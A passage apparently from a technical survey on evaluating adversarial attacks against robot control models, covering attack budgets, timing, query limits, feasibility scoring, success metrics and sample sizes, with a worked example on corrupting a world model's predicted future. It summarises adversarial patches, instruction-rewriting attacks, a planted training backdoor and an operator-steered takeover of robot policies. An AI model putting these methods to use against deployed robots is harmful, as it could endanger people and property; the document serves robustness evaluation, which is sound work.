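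The choice of norm determines whether an attacker can perturb some inputs less in order to perturb others more. The Euclidean norm allows this, but the maximum norm doesn't, because it limits each value separately. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan et al., 2025) gives an example with a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot still reached the goal when the attack spread its budget evenly over the state inputs, but it ran into hazards and never arrived when the attack concentrated the same budget on inputs about what lay ahead. This is a single example, and the robot used state inputs rather than camera images.

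If the attacker can change something other than pixels, the budget needs other units. In *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), the attacker places obstacles near the robot, so the budget is a number of obstacles. With three obstacles, π0.5's success rate was 14.2%, and with five it collapsed completely. Two other methods of placing three obstacles left it at 42.6% and 39.0%, so an obstacle count, like ε, doesn't determine the damage. A budget of this kind should also require that the robot can still do the task, because otherwise the attacker could block it with a wall.

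*SABER* (2026) deals with an attacker who rewrites the instruction, and it counts editing steps, uses of editing tools, or changed characters.

### Attacking only some of the steps

*BadWAM* lets the attacker alter the image at every replanning step. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) instead caps the number of attacked steps. Let b_t be 1 if the attacker interferes at step t and 0 if not. The cap is then

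b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where L is the length of the episode and Γ is much smaller than L. The attacker now has to decide when to interfere as well as how. For a robot arm, the moment before the grasp might be worth more than twenty steps of carrying.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, use the same kind of cap to train walking robots against an attacker that disturbs their state readings and actions. They argue that an attacker that interferes at every step wastes most of its effort on moments when the robot is stable. A robot trained against such an attacker also tends to become overcautious, because it learns to expect constant disturbance, and its real weak points remain.

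A budget can cap the number of attacked steps without specifying whether they must be consecutive. An intruder can switch an attack on and off, but a sticker stays in place, and someone with a laser may have only a few seconds before a guard notices. *Beyond Patch Removal* tests a single run of consecutive steps. Its attacker adds a patch covering about 5% of each of the two cameras' images while OpenVLA-OFT performs the long LIBERO tasks. After the patch is removed, the policy continues with clean images for its remaining steps. The table shows how often it still completed the task.

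| Time until removal | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Random action errors of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| 2 s | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% |

Two seconds were enough to ruin most episodes. The size of the errors doesn't explain this, since random errors just as large did far less harm (last column). In a further control, the errors kept pointing in one direction, and 87.0% of episodes were still recoverable after two seconds.

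The experiment measured time from the moment the patch began to change the policy's actions more than a random patch would, not from the first image that contained it, so some episodes were already lost at 0 s. A real attacker would need the patch in view for longer than the table suggests, and a time limit based on how long an attacker can stay unnoticed should start when the patch first appears.

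### Counting queries

The 17 queries in *BadWAM* consist of one clean image and eight pairs of altered ones. Each pair shows which of two opposite alterations changes the actions more, and the search moves in that direction. More queries strengthened the attack only a little. Raising the number of altered images from 1 to 32 lowered task success from 67.8% to 60.3% for the version that generates the future and the actions together, and from 72.1% to 65.9% for the version that generates the future first. Most of the drop came within the first 16 altered images.

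The limit on those queries depends on where the attacker sends them. If they go to the policy running the robot, something has to stop the robot from acting on each answer. An attacker with a private copy of the weights can query it without limit, but also has gradients and could use the stronger white-box attack. The *BadWAM* attacker fits best where a server answers trial queries without moving anything, or where the attacker owns a second robot whose software they can run but not read. A threat model should say which of these two cases it assumes, because queries are naturally limited on the server but hardly limited on the attacker's own robot.

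### Keeping up with a moving robot

A simulator waits while the attacker computes, but a real robot doesn't. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, express the limit as

time available = time between images − time the policy needs to respond

For a robot that replans, the relevant interval is the time between replanning steps. An attacker who needs longer than that has to delay the robot or miss some of the images. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, OpenVLA-OFT outputs eight actions at a time and the robot carries out 20 per second, so it replans every 0.4 seconds. Fast-WAM outputs 32 actions at a time, so at the same speed it would replan every 1.6 seconds even if the robot carried out all of them before taking a new image.

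The attack in *BadWAM* is much too slow for this. Against the version that generates the future and the actions together, each replanning step took 2.59 seconds with one altered image and 28.68 seconds with 32. Against the version that generates the future first, it took 2.79 to 30.94 seconds. Li and colleagues warn that these times come from a prototype that also collects a lot of statistics, and don't represent the best possible speed.

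Better code might not make the attack fast enough, though. Each extra query added about 0.84 seconds for one version and 0.91 for the other. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.81 seconds for a single response from the version that generates the future first. The hardware may have differed, but the similarity suggests that most of the attack's time is spent running the model. The eight rounds of the search also have to run in sequence, because each starts from the result of the last. At 0.81 seconds per response, they would take about 6.5 seconds even if the attacker ran both queries of each pair at once on separate machines.

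A model that needs less compute would help the attacker more. The version of Fast-WAM that outputs only actions responds in 0.19 seconds, so eight rounds would take about 1.5 seconds. Li and colleagues found that image changes computed on this version also work on the version that generates the future and the actions together. The target's success rate was 64.1% with these changes, compared with 61.5% with changes computed on the target itself and 71.0% with random noise. An attacker with fast hardware might therefore just keep up with a robot that replans every 1.6 seconds, but not with one that replans every 0.4 seconds.

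Attackers can avoid the deadline by preparing the change in advance. Tekgul and colleagues tested this on the video game Pong, where a player program had about 16 milliseconds to spare between frames. One older attack took 5.3 seconds to compute during the game and would have missed about 100 of the player's decisions. A second took only 1.3 milliseconds, but it had to alter earlier frames already stored in the player's memory. Two new attacks took 36 to 138 seconds to compute a single pattern before the game, then 0.03 milliseconds to add it to each frame. At ε = 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, they ruined the player's score as thoroughly as the slower methods did.

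An attacker can also compute a perturbation for images that haven't arrived yet. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) did the same for voice commands, using the sound received so far to choose the interference to add next. The attack worked, but less well than one with no time limit.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, records the cost of preparing an attack separately from the cost of carrying it out. For the second, it counts the attacked steps and how often the attacker runs a model forwards or computes gradients at each one. Split this way, the attacks look quite different from one another:

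| Attack | Before the episode | At each attacked step |
|---|---|---|
| *BadWAM*, black-box | Nothing | 17 queries |
| Pan and colleagues, π0.5 | Nothing | 40 gradient steps through the policy |
| Zhang, Tao and colleagues, OpenVLA | Nothing | 6 gradient steps through the image encoder, about 0.36 s |
| UADA, the earlier patch attack on OpenVLA | About 15 hours on one high-end processor | Nothing |
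| Tekgul and colleagues, Pong | 36 to 138 s | 0.03 ms |

Zhang, Tao and colleagues present their 0.06 seconds per gradient step as a large time saving over the 15 hours needed to make a UADA patch. That saving helps someone testing many policies, but an attacker facing a moving robot may do better with the patch, because it needs no further computation once it is made.

### A budget for the warehouse intruder

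The network intruder in the warehouse can replace the overhead camera's images and has the policy's weights. Suppose the arm replans every 0.4 seconds, the policy takes 0.1 seconds to respond, and the owner installs a retrained policy each month. The evaluator could then set these limits:

| Part of the budget | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change per pixel value | 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, then no limit | Nobody watches the video, so nothing holds the intruder to small changes |
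| Area | All of the overhead image, none of the wrist image | The intruder replaces whole frames from one camera |
| Attacked steps | Every step, and separately a single stretch of two seconds | The intruder may or may not keep the connection |
| Queries to the live policy | None | Each one would move the arm, and the intruder has a copy |
| Computing time per step | 0.3 s | Anything slower would make the arm pause |
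| Preparation | One month | After that, the weights change |

The first row matters most to the owner. If the robot fails when the intruder freezes the picture, its success rate at 8 grey levels has little practical importance. The evaluator can also run one extra test without the 0.3-second limit. If the robot withstands a thorough search under those conditions, it will probably withstand a time-limited one.

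### Costs outside the image

None of these limits captures how hard it is to get onto the network in the first place. Security engineers have rated this kind of difficulty for years. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, does so through the "attack potential" that an attack requires. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, offers a very similar method. Both score five factors and add up the points:

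| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Closely guarded secrets: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Difficult access: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

Under ISO/SAE 21434, an attack with 13 points or fewer has high feasibility. A total of 14 to 19 means medium feasibility, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An evaluator might score three attacks on the warehouse arm like this:

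| | Move a heavy box onto a light one | Leave a textured ball on the shelf | Alter the overhead video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **4 (high feasibility)** | **18 (medium)** | **23 (low)** |

The individual scores are judgements, and another evaluator could reasonably move any one by a step. The ordering is more robust. A visitor can move a box with no preparation, whereas the ball takes about a week of computing and someone who knows how to do it. The video attack also needs a network specialist and some knowledge of the building's systems. Ranking the attacks by an image norm would give quite a different order, because altering every pixel by 8 grey levels is a smaller change under the maximum norm than moving a box.

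The ratings can also determine which attacks a threat model covers. Common Criteria evaluators test whether a product resists attackers up to a stated attack potential. A robot's owner could likewise ask for tests of every attack rated below 20 points, which would include the ball but not the video.

Scores go out of date, however. If somebody publishes a working texture for the ball, the next attacker needs a printer instead of an expert and a week of computing, and the total could fall from 18 to about 4. An attack with a low feasibility rating can also still do harm, which is why ISO/SAE 21434 combines feasibility with a separate rating of the damage.

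The two standards label their totals in opposite directions. The video attack's 23 points are "high" under Common Criteria, which rates how capable the attacker must be, and "low" under ISO/SAE 21434, which rates how feasible the attack is. If an evaluator reports only the label, some readers will probably interpret it backwards.

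## Measuring harm in closed-loop trials

Once the threat model is written, the evaluator can run the robot against the attacker it describes and count what goes wrong. This count is hard to interpret because robots also fail when nobody attacks them, and because published "attack success rates" measure several different things.

### What "attack success" can mean

An untargeted attack on the warehouse arm succeeds whenever the arm doesn't pack the item in time. A targeted attack succeeds only if the arm does what the attacker chose, such as putting the item in a competitor's box. A safety violation is a harmful event, such as knocking over a shelf, and can happen even if the arm goes on to pack the item correctly.

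Sending an item to the wrong box is also a task failure, so the rate of that chosen behaviour can't exceed the task failure rate. The rate of safety violations can be higher or lower than either of these rates.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of adversarial patches on VLAs. It introduced UADA, the patch attack that several later studies use for comparison, along with UPA and TMA. UADA and UPA are untargeted attacks, which push the robot's actions away from the correct ones. UADA maximizes the error relative to the largest error possible, while UPA mainly changes the direction in which the hand moves. TMA is a targeted attack that tries to hold chosen parts of the action at a fixed value.

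They tested the patches on four versions of OpenVLA, with 500 episodes for each group of LIBERO tasks. The patches covered about 5% of the image, in places where they did not hide the robot or any object. These are the failure rates for patches prepared on simulated data and aimed at the three numbers that move the hand:

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
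| Random-noise patch | 28.8% | 14.8% | 21.0% | 48.4% | 28.3% |
| UPA | 96.2% | 77.8% | 88.0% | 96.8% | 89.7% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TMA is a targeted attack, but its 100% is also a failure rate. In these trials its target was zero for all three numbers, which would keep the hand where it is. A hand that never moves will fail the task, but so will one that moves wildly, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the attacker got the behaviour they chose.

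Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, ran existing attacks on three VLAs and reported separate rates for any task failure, for episodes in which the arm stays still throughout, and for episodes in which it carries out a sequence of actions specified by the attacker. They found that existing attacks mostly caused untargeted failures or froze the arm. They had to plant a backdoor during training to make the arm carry out a long sequence specified by the attacker.

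A table of attack success rates is easy to misread when the rates count different outcomes. On SpatialVLA, one of the three models, UADA scored 39.45% and an attack called FreezeVLA scored 73.32%, but UADA's figure counts all failures and FreezeVLA's counts only frozen arms. A frozen arm doesn't complete its task, so FreezeVLA's failure rate must be at least 73.32% and could be much higher.

Since then, *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* has achieved attacker-chosen behaviour without a backdoor, on smaller policies that generate actions step by step from random numbers. An attack counted as successful only if the robot reached a target given to the human operator but not to the policy. Operators succeeded in all 40 trials on each of four tasks. An older method, which uses one fixed pattern and no operator, succeeded in none.

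### Unsafe episodes that count as successes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, measured safety violations directly. Their method adds one hazardous object to a simulated LIBERO scene and moves it around, up to ten times, until the robot does something unsafe. The instruction stays the same and the robot can still complete the task safely. They define three kinds of violation:

- A state-level violation is a single dangerous event, for example the gripper closing on a knife.
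- A cumulative violation occurs when an event happens more than a set number of times in an episode, for example repeated knocks against the same object.
- A conditional violation needs two events in order, for example picking up an open bottle and then tilting it.

Averaged over ten groups of scenes, the six policies they tested committed the violation in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes. The two policies at the ends of that range were:

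| | Violations | Task success in the same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 39.1% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 62.1% |

The task success and unsafe episode rates for π0.5 add up to 157.6%, so at least 57.6% of its episodes were both successful and unsafe. An evaluator who counted only task failures would have recorded all of those as harmless. π0.5 does better than the other policy on task success but worse on safety, perhaps because the other policy rarely reaches the knife and so has few chances to pick it up.

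One attack can therefore be scored in several valid ways. *SABER*, which rewrites the robot's instruction, reduced task success by 20.6%, lengthened the sequence of actions by 55% and raised constraint violations by 33%. The longer sequences also affect the failure rate, because an episode normally counts as a failure when time runs out. An evaluator who doubled the time limit might record fewer failures from the same attack, so evaluators should report the limit they used.

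The evaluator should choose which outcome to measure, based on the attacker's goal, before running any trials. For the warehouse intruder, who wants to disrupt the business, task failure is the natural measure. If the owner cares more about falling shelves, the evaluator should count those in every episode, including episodes in which the arm packs the item.

### Why a change in one action says little about the task

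The difference between the policy's outputs on a clean image and an altered one is a weak guide to how often the robot fails. Many attacks maximise this difference, and some papers report it as an experimental result. Measuring it takes far less work than running whole episodes.

An attack can change the model's chosen output at every replanning step and hardly affect where the hand goes, partly because the changes can be small. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 values, and neighbouring values differ by only about 0.007.

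Larger changes don't line up neatly with failure either. Wang and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the actions, as a percentage of the largest possible error. Here are the results for attacks on the hand's three position values, with a simpler untargeted attack for comparison:

| | Simulated data: action error | Simulated data: failures | Real-world data: action error | Real-world data: failures |
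|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler attack | 11.4% | 99.5% | 23.8% | 78.8% |
| UPA | 14.5% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 70.7% |
| UADA | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% | 100% |

"Simulated" and "real-world" refer to the data used to prepare the patches. All the failures occurred in LIBERO. With both kinds of data, UPA changed the actions more than the simpler attack but caused fewer failures. Patches prepared on real-world data also produced larger action errors overall than those prepared on simulated data, without causing more failures. This comparison is looser because the action errors come from different sets of images.

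The failure rate depends on which part of the action the attack changes. When TMA held one of the hand's three rotations at zero, the failure rate averaged only 67.6%, and on the Object tasks it was 37.4%. The paper's supplement shows an episode in which the attack didn't change the outcome because picking up a bowl doesn't require that rotation.

Task failure doesn't show whether a targeted attack achieved its goal, since either can happen without the other. In *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked policies that control a surgical robot working on foam and artificial tissue. Some attacks aimed only to disrupt the task, while others aimed to steer a chosen joint in a chosen direction. One steering attack cut a policy's success from 9 of 10 trials to none, but on average the joint shifted by 1.1% of its normal movement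 in the wrong direction.

In the takeover study's simulated navigation task, by contrast, the patterns pushed the predicted action in the intended direction for only 66% to 70% of test images, compared with about 50% by chance. The operators still reached their target every time because they watched the robot and corrected its course.

### Four conditions to run

A failure rate under attack means little on its own. The evaluator needs at least four conditions, with the same tasks, starting positions and time limit in each:

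1. **Clean runs** give the number of failures that happen anyway.
2. **Matched random noise** has the same size limit, area, position and timing as the attack. For a patch, this means a random patch of the same size in the same place.
3. **The attack** follows the threat model exactly.
4. **A stronger attacker** has everything the stated attacker has and something more, such as the policy's weights, a longer search or a larger ε.

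The drop in performance from clean runs to runs with random noise shows how fragile the policy is to interference in general. The further drop from noise to the attack shows what the attacker's search adds, and the noise runs in *BadWAM* showed that this can be the smaller of the two drops. The stronger attacker gives some idea of how much the threat model's limits protect the robot, and also helps reveal a faulty test.

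In the table of patch results above, the random patch raised the average failure rate by less than 5 points, so nearly all of UADA's effect came from its pattern. But on the Spatial tasks, the random patch nearly doubled the failure rate, from 15.3% to 28.8%. An evaluator who tested the random patch on only one group of tasks could misjudge how much of UADA's effect came from its pattern.

Leaving out the clean runs can do worse damage. The main comparison in *AttackVLA* gives no failure rate for models without an attack. Li, Zhao and colleagues themselves warn, in discussing the backdoor attacks, that some of the failures they counted may come from the model's own limitations. We can get a rough idea of how many by looking at the copies of each model that they trained with a backdoor, which they also tested with the trigger absent:

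| Model | Failures under UADA | Failures under TMA | Failures of backdoored copies, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100% | 100% | 7.6–12.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 39.45% | 54.65% | 39.0–42.9% |
| π0-fast | – | 24.75% | 22.3–24.5% |

The copies had extra training, so they may be more or less reliable than the originals. Still, the figures suggest that UADA had almost no effect on SpatialVLA, and that TMA had almost no effect on π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. UADA's 39% attack success rate on SpatialVLA would then mostly measure how often SpatialVLA fails without an attack.

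### Counting failures among episodes that succeed when clean

The usual remedy is to take the episodes that the robot completes without the attack and measure what share of them it fails under attack. This requires a paired test, in which the evaluator runs each starting position once without the attack and once with it.

Take an invented test of 200 starting positions, with a policy about as reliable as OpenVLA:

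| | Completed under attack | Failed under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed when clean** | 84 | 66 | 150 |
| **Failed when clean** | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| **Total** | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The robot failed 110 of 200 attacked episodes, or 55%, but 44 of those episodes also failed in the clean runs. Among the 150 episodes that the robot completed when clean, the attack caused 66 to fail, or 44%. The evaluator could also report that the success rate fell by 30 percentage points, from 75% to 45%, or that the number of successes fell by 40%. All four figures are accurate descriptions of the same trials, so a report should print the full table of clean and attacked outcomes, or at least say which figure it uses.

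The choice can change which tasks look vulnerable. When Wang and colleagues prepared UPA on real-world data, it led to failure in 72.8% of Long episodes and 57.0% of Object episodes, so the Long tasks seem easier to attack. But the clean policies had failed 46.3% of the Long episodes and only 11.6% of the Object ones. If the attack never rescued an episode that would otherwise have failed, the share of clean successes that it broke was

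(72.8 − 46.3) / (100 − 46.3) = 49% for the Long tasks

(57.0 − 11.6) / (100 − 11.6) = 51% for the Object tasks

so the two groups were about equally vulnerable. If the attack did rescue some episodes, as it rescued 6 in the invented test, the true shares would be somewhat higher.

This way of counting can overstate an attack's effect, because some clean successes are luck. If a policy has a 75% chance of completing any given episode, whatever the starting position, then about 37 of its 150 successes will fail when the evaluator reruns them without an attack. An attack that did nothing would therefore appear to break 25% of the clean successes. In a simulator, the evaluator can reduce the problem by fixing the random numbers that the policy and the simulator use. On a real arm, the best check is to run each selected episode a second time without the attack and report the result next to the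 attack's.

In the real-robot trials of the first patch study, Wang and colleagues counted only tasks that the policy could do without the patch, and found that it failed 43% of the time with the patch in view, according to the supplement. They don't report a second round of trials without the patch, so some of those failures may have happened by chance.

### When a stronger attacker seems to do less harm

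Giving the attacker more freedom never raises V. If a stronger attacker seems to do less harm than a weaker one, this "hardness inversion" is a sign of a faulty test, unless the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Evaluators can check for inversions in any results that include more than one attacker.

The untargeted attacks in *AttackVLA* appear to understate how often an attacker could make a policy fail. An attacker who wants any failure can use any patch that a targeted attacker could, so the best untargeted attack must cause at least as many failures as the best targeted one. On SpatialVLA, however, the targeted attack, TMA, led to failure in 54.65% of episodes on average, compared with 39.45% for UADA and 43.55% for UPA, which are untargeted. The gap was much wider on the Spatial tasks, at 60% against 25% and 28%. The untargeted attacks evidently missed more effective patches that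 were available to them, possibly because they maximise the error in the actions, which is only a proxy for failure.

FreezeVLA optimises whole images and the other attacks optimise patches, so neither kind of attacker can do everything the other can. FreezeVLA's higher score on the same model is therefore not an inversion.

Small differences aren't inversions either. In the surgical study's suturing task, one policy succeeded in 1 of 10 trials under a disruptive attack and in 0 of 10 under the corresponding steering attack, a difference of only one trial.

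When an inversion is real, the evaluator can narrow down the cause by checking the quantity the attack was designed to maximise. If a white-box attack changes the actions less than a black-box one, its search has failed, and more steps or a different starting point may help. If it changes the actions more but causes fewer task failures, the search is working but the objective is poor.

The software connecting the search to the objective can be faulty even when both are sound. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) re-examined 13 defences for image classifiers. In one case, the original evaluators had used a correct attack but given it the classifier's prediction instead of the true label, so it pushed the image away from the wrong class. The robot equivalent might be an attack that works on pixels from 0 to 1 while the policy expects −1 to 1, which would halve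 ε without anybody noticing. For another defence, three attacks left accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%, so stopping after the first would have made the defence look fairly good.

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that catch errors of this kind, and most of them carry over to robots:

- Run the attack on a model that is known to be weak. If the attack fails there, the attack is broken.
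- Raise ε until the attack succeeds every time. With no limit on the pixels, a policy that depends on its camera should fail.
- Double the number of search steps. If this causes more failures, the original search was too short.
- Compare attacks case by case as well as on average.

Two attacks that each make the robot fail in half the episodes may succeed in different halves, so an attacker who can choose between them in advance could make it fail in every episode. For each starting position, the evaluator should therefore record whether *any* permitted attack made the robot fail.

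If a policy behaves randomly, trying many attacks also gives the robot more chances to fail by accident. *RedVLA* reran scenes that it had already adjusted for π0.5 and found that a single trial produced the violation 59.3% of the time, while at least one of five trials produced it 87.7% of the time. An evaluator who reports the worst of five attacks should therefore compare it with the worst of five clean runs, not with a single clean run.

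### How many episodes are enough

Suppose the arm completes 14 of 20 episodes under attack. The measured success rate is 70%, but another 20 episodes would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success rate *p* measured over *n* episodes, the Wilson interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

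with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the middle of the interval is 0.668 and it extends 0.187 either way, so it runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. The attack may have left the robot working most of the time or less than half the time.

A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), is common but unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 40 successes in 40 trials, as in the takeover study, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

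Before the trials start, the evaluator should work out how many episodes they need to detect the effect they care about. A usual aim is 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, four out of five such experiments will find it. To tell a success rate p₁ from a success rate p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

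For 90% and 80%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 episodes per condition. The number depends very strongly on the size of the difference:

| True success rates | Episodes needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 |
| 90% and 70% | 59 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |

A small experiment can be enough to detect a very strong attack. Jin, Chen and colleagues ran 10 trials per condition, which is enough to distinguish 9 successes from 0, but not from 6, the result for one of their weaker attacks on the same policy. With 10 trials each, two robots that both succeed 75% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about one comparison out of five.

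Running each starting position both with and without the attack reduces the number of episodes needed to detect harm. If the attack turns success into failure in 12% of pairs and failure into success in 2%, the success rate falls by 10 percentage points. A paired test needs about 110 starting positions, or 220 episodes, to detect this drop, compared with roughly 400 episodes in total for two separate groups.

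If a rare but serious harm, such as the arm knocking over a shelf, never occurs in *n* independent episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Twenty episodes without an accident are therefore consistent with an accident rate of about one in seven, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such episodes.

### Episodes that resemble one another

All these formulas assume the episodes are independent, which they usually aren't. A standard LIBERO test of 500 episodes covers only ten tasks, and if an attack works on one attempt at a task, it probably works on most other attempts at that task.

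The results for UPA on the Object tasks, prepared on real-world data, give an idea of the size of the problem. The average failure rate was 57.0%, and the standard deviation from one task to another was 23.6 points. Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives an interval of about 53% to 61%. If the evaluator wants to say something about *other* tasks of the same kind, the ten task averages are the real data, and the interval is

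57.0 ± 2.26 × 23.6 / √10 = 57.0 ± 16.9

or about 40% to 74%. (The 2.26 replaces 1.96 because there are only ten values.) For that purpose the 500 episodes are worth about 44 independent ones. Running 100 attempts per task instead of 50 would barely narrow the interval, but adding ten more tasks would.

The narrower interval is fine if the robot will only ever do those ten tasks. The warehouse arm handles new goods every week, so its owner needs the wider one.

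The repeated trials in *RedVLA* also show that some scenes were much more dangerous than others. At least one of five trials produced a violation in 87.7% of scenes. If every scene had the same 59.3% chance of a violation in each trial, that figure would have been 98.9%.

Trials can cluster by operator and by patch as well as by task. In the takeover study, four people each ran ten trials per task, so the 40 trials are less informative about how a fifth person would do than trials with 40 different operators would be. A patch that stays the same throughout a test is also a single sample. A search started from a different random seed might have produced a better or worse patch, and 500 episodes with one patch can't show how much the results would vary. Dividing the episodes among three or four separately prepared patches would measure that variation.

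An average over tasks can also hide the tasks an attacker would pick. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers, where "90% robust accuracy" doesn't show which images are easiest to attack. If the intruder can wait until the arm is handling glass bottles, the owner needs the failure rate for glass bottles. The evaluator should report each task separately and test the worst one again with new episodes, because when ten tasks are each tested on a small sample, the one with the worst result usually looks worse than it is.

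### Moving from the simulator to a real arm

Samples of this size are practical in simulation but often not on real robots. Four conditions with 200 episodes each make 800 episodes. If each takes two minutes, including the time to reset the scene, the trials need about 27 hours of continuous work.

There is no reliable way to infer real-world results from simulated ones. UADA caused failure in 100% of simulated episodes and 43% of real ones, which used a different arm and different tasks. With TMA, the failure rate of π0-fast instead rose from 24.75% in simulation to 42.5% in 200 trials on a real arm. That increase may have little to do with the attack, because the backdoored copies of π0-fast failed 40% of their real trials without the trigger. The hazardous objects in *RedVLA* remained fairly effective on real robots. Violations occurred in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task,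 on two robots that completed over 90% of their tasks in clean trials.

A reasonable compromise is to use the simulator to find the most damaging attacks and the most vulnerable tasks, then test only those on the real arm. For an attack that cuts success from 90% to 50%, about 20 real episodes per condition are usually enough to confirm the effect, but not to measure its size precisely.

Real trials have some problems that simulators don't. Daylight changes, grippers wear and cameras get bumped, so if all the clean runs take place in the morning and all the attacks in the afternoon, the evaluator may mistake the effects of these changes for the effect of the attack. Running the conditions in random order avoids this. The person who resets the scene may also place objects a little differently when they know an attack is coming. They will see a printed patch, but if the control condition uses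 a random patch of the same size, they don't need to know which patch is the attack.

The evaluator also has to keep people and equipment safe, which is why the surgical trials used foam and artificial tissue. Someone will need to stand by with an emergency stop and will sometimes press it before the arm hits anything. A stopped episode is a task failure, but whether it also counts as a safety violation depends on how the evaluator defines one. The evaluator should choose that definition before the first trial, because the most dangerous attacks will cause the most emergency stops, and leaving out the stopped episodes would make these attacks look safer than they are.

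## A complete example: attacking a robot's predicted future

Chen and colleagues' attack on predicted futures is a good example to work through in full. They set out their threat model, which they call capability-based, in a table, and they report enough numbers for a reader to check their main conclusions, several of which don't hold up.

The paper's central idea is that more than one component can use a world-action model's prediction. The policy may use it to choose movements, and a separate planner or safety check may also rely on it. The paper argues that a policy can withstand a corrupted prediction while the planner or the check fails, so testing the policy alone isn't enough.

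### The published threat model

The robot runs a WAM that predicts a short future before it acts, and another component makes a decision based on that prediction. This component may be a safety gate that aborts a movement if the predicted outcome looks bad, a planner that compares the predicted results of several possible movements, or a checker that approves or rejects a plan.

The attacker knows the WAM's weights and can change the camera image by at most ε under the maximum norm. They can't modify the weights, have no access to the internals of the component that uses the prediction, and don't know the true future. They want either to push the predicted future as far as possible from the one the model would otherwise produce, or to steer it towards a scene of their choice.

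Harm means a wrong decision, such as a changed verdict from the checker or a bad choice by the planner. Chen and colleagues also count divergence of the prediction as harm and use task success as a control.

A reader learns much more from this threat model than from ε alone. The entry for harm is the weakest, because a wrong prediction does no damage until something acts on it. One of the exclusions also rules nothing out, since nobody knows the true future of a real robot.

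### A policy with feedback and a planner without it

LingBot-VA's own policy is the first to use the prediction. According to *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026), the model predicts four frames of compressed video, works out the 16 actions that should produce them, and carries out those actions. Images of what really happened then replace the predicted frames in its memory, and the next prediction starts from those images. A bad prediction can therefore spoil one batch of actions, but the model doesn't base later predictions on it.

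A planner, by contrast, predicts the result of each of several candidate movements and picks the movement with the best predicted result. Chen and colleagues argue that nothing corrects such a planner, because it relies only on its predictions.

The two users differ less than this argument suggests. The argument holds for a checker that approves a movement once, before it starts, but it applies less to the tested planner, which received a new image every five steps. If the attacker alters every image, the feedback that reaches the policy is also false.

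### Corrupting a prediction and steering it

The model encodes a predicted future as a long list of numbers, *z*. Chen and colleagues measure corruption as

corruption = 1 − cos(z_attacked, z_clean)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The attacker uses gradients to find the image change that increases this quantity most. Averaged over five tasks, the results for LingBot-VA were:

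| ε | Attack | Random noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.002 | about 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.006 | about 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.266 | 0.013 | about 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.109 | about 4 |

The headline figure of 60 times comes from the smallest ε, where the attack did the least damage. It is also imprecise, because the noise figure is rounded to 0.002 and the true ratio could be anywhere from 54 to 90. The absolute figures are more useful. At ε = 0.2, the predicted video showed smeared and ghosted objects that any viewer would notice.

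At a small budget (ε = 0.1), the attack changed the predicted future about 24 times as much as it changed the model's encoding of the current image. At ε = 0.8, it changed the prediction only about twice as much, so much of the effect at that larger budget may be general damage to the image.

Steering was harder. To measure it, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to the attacker's chosen future the attack closed:

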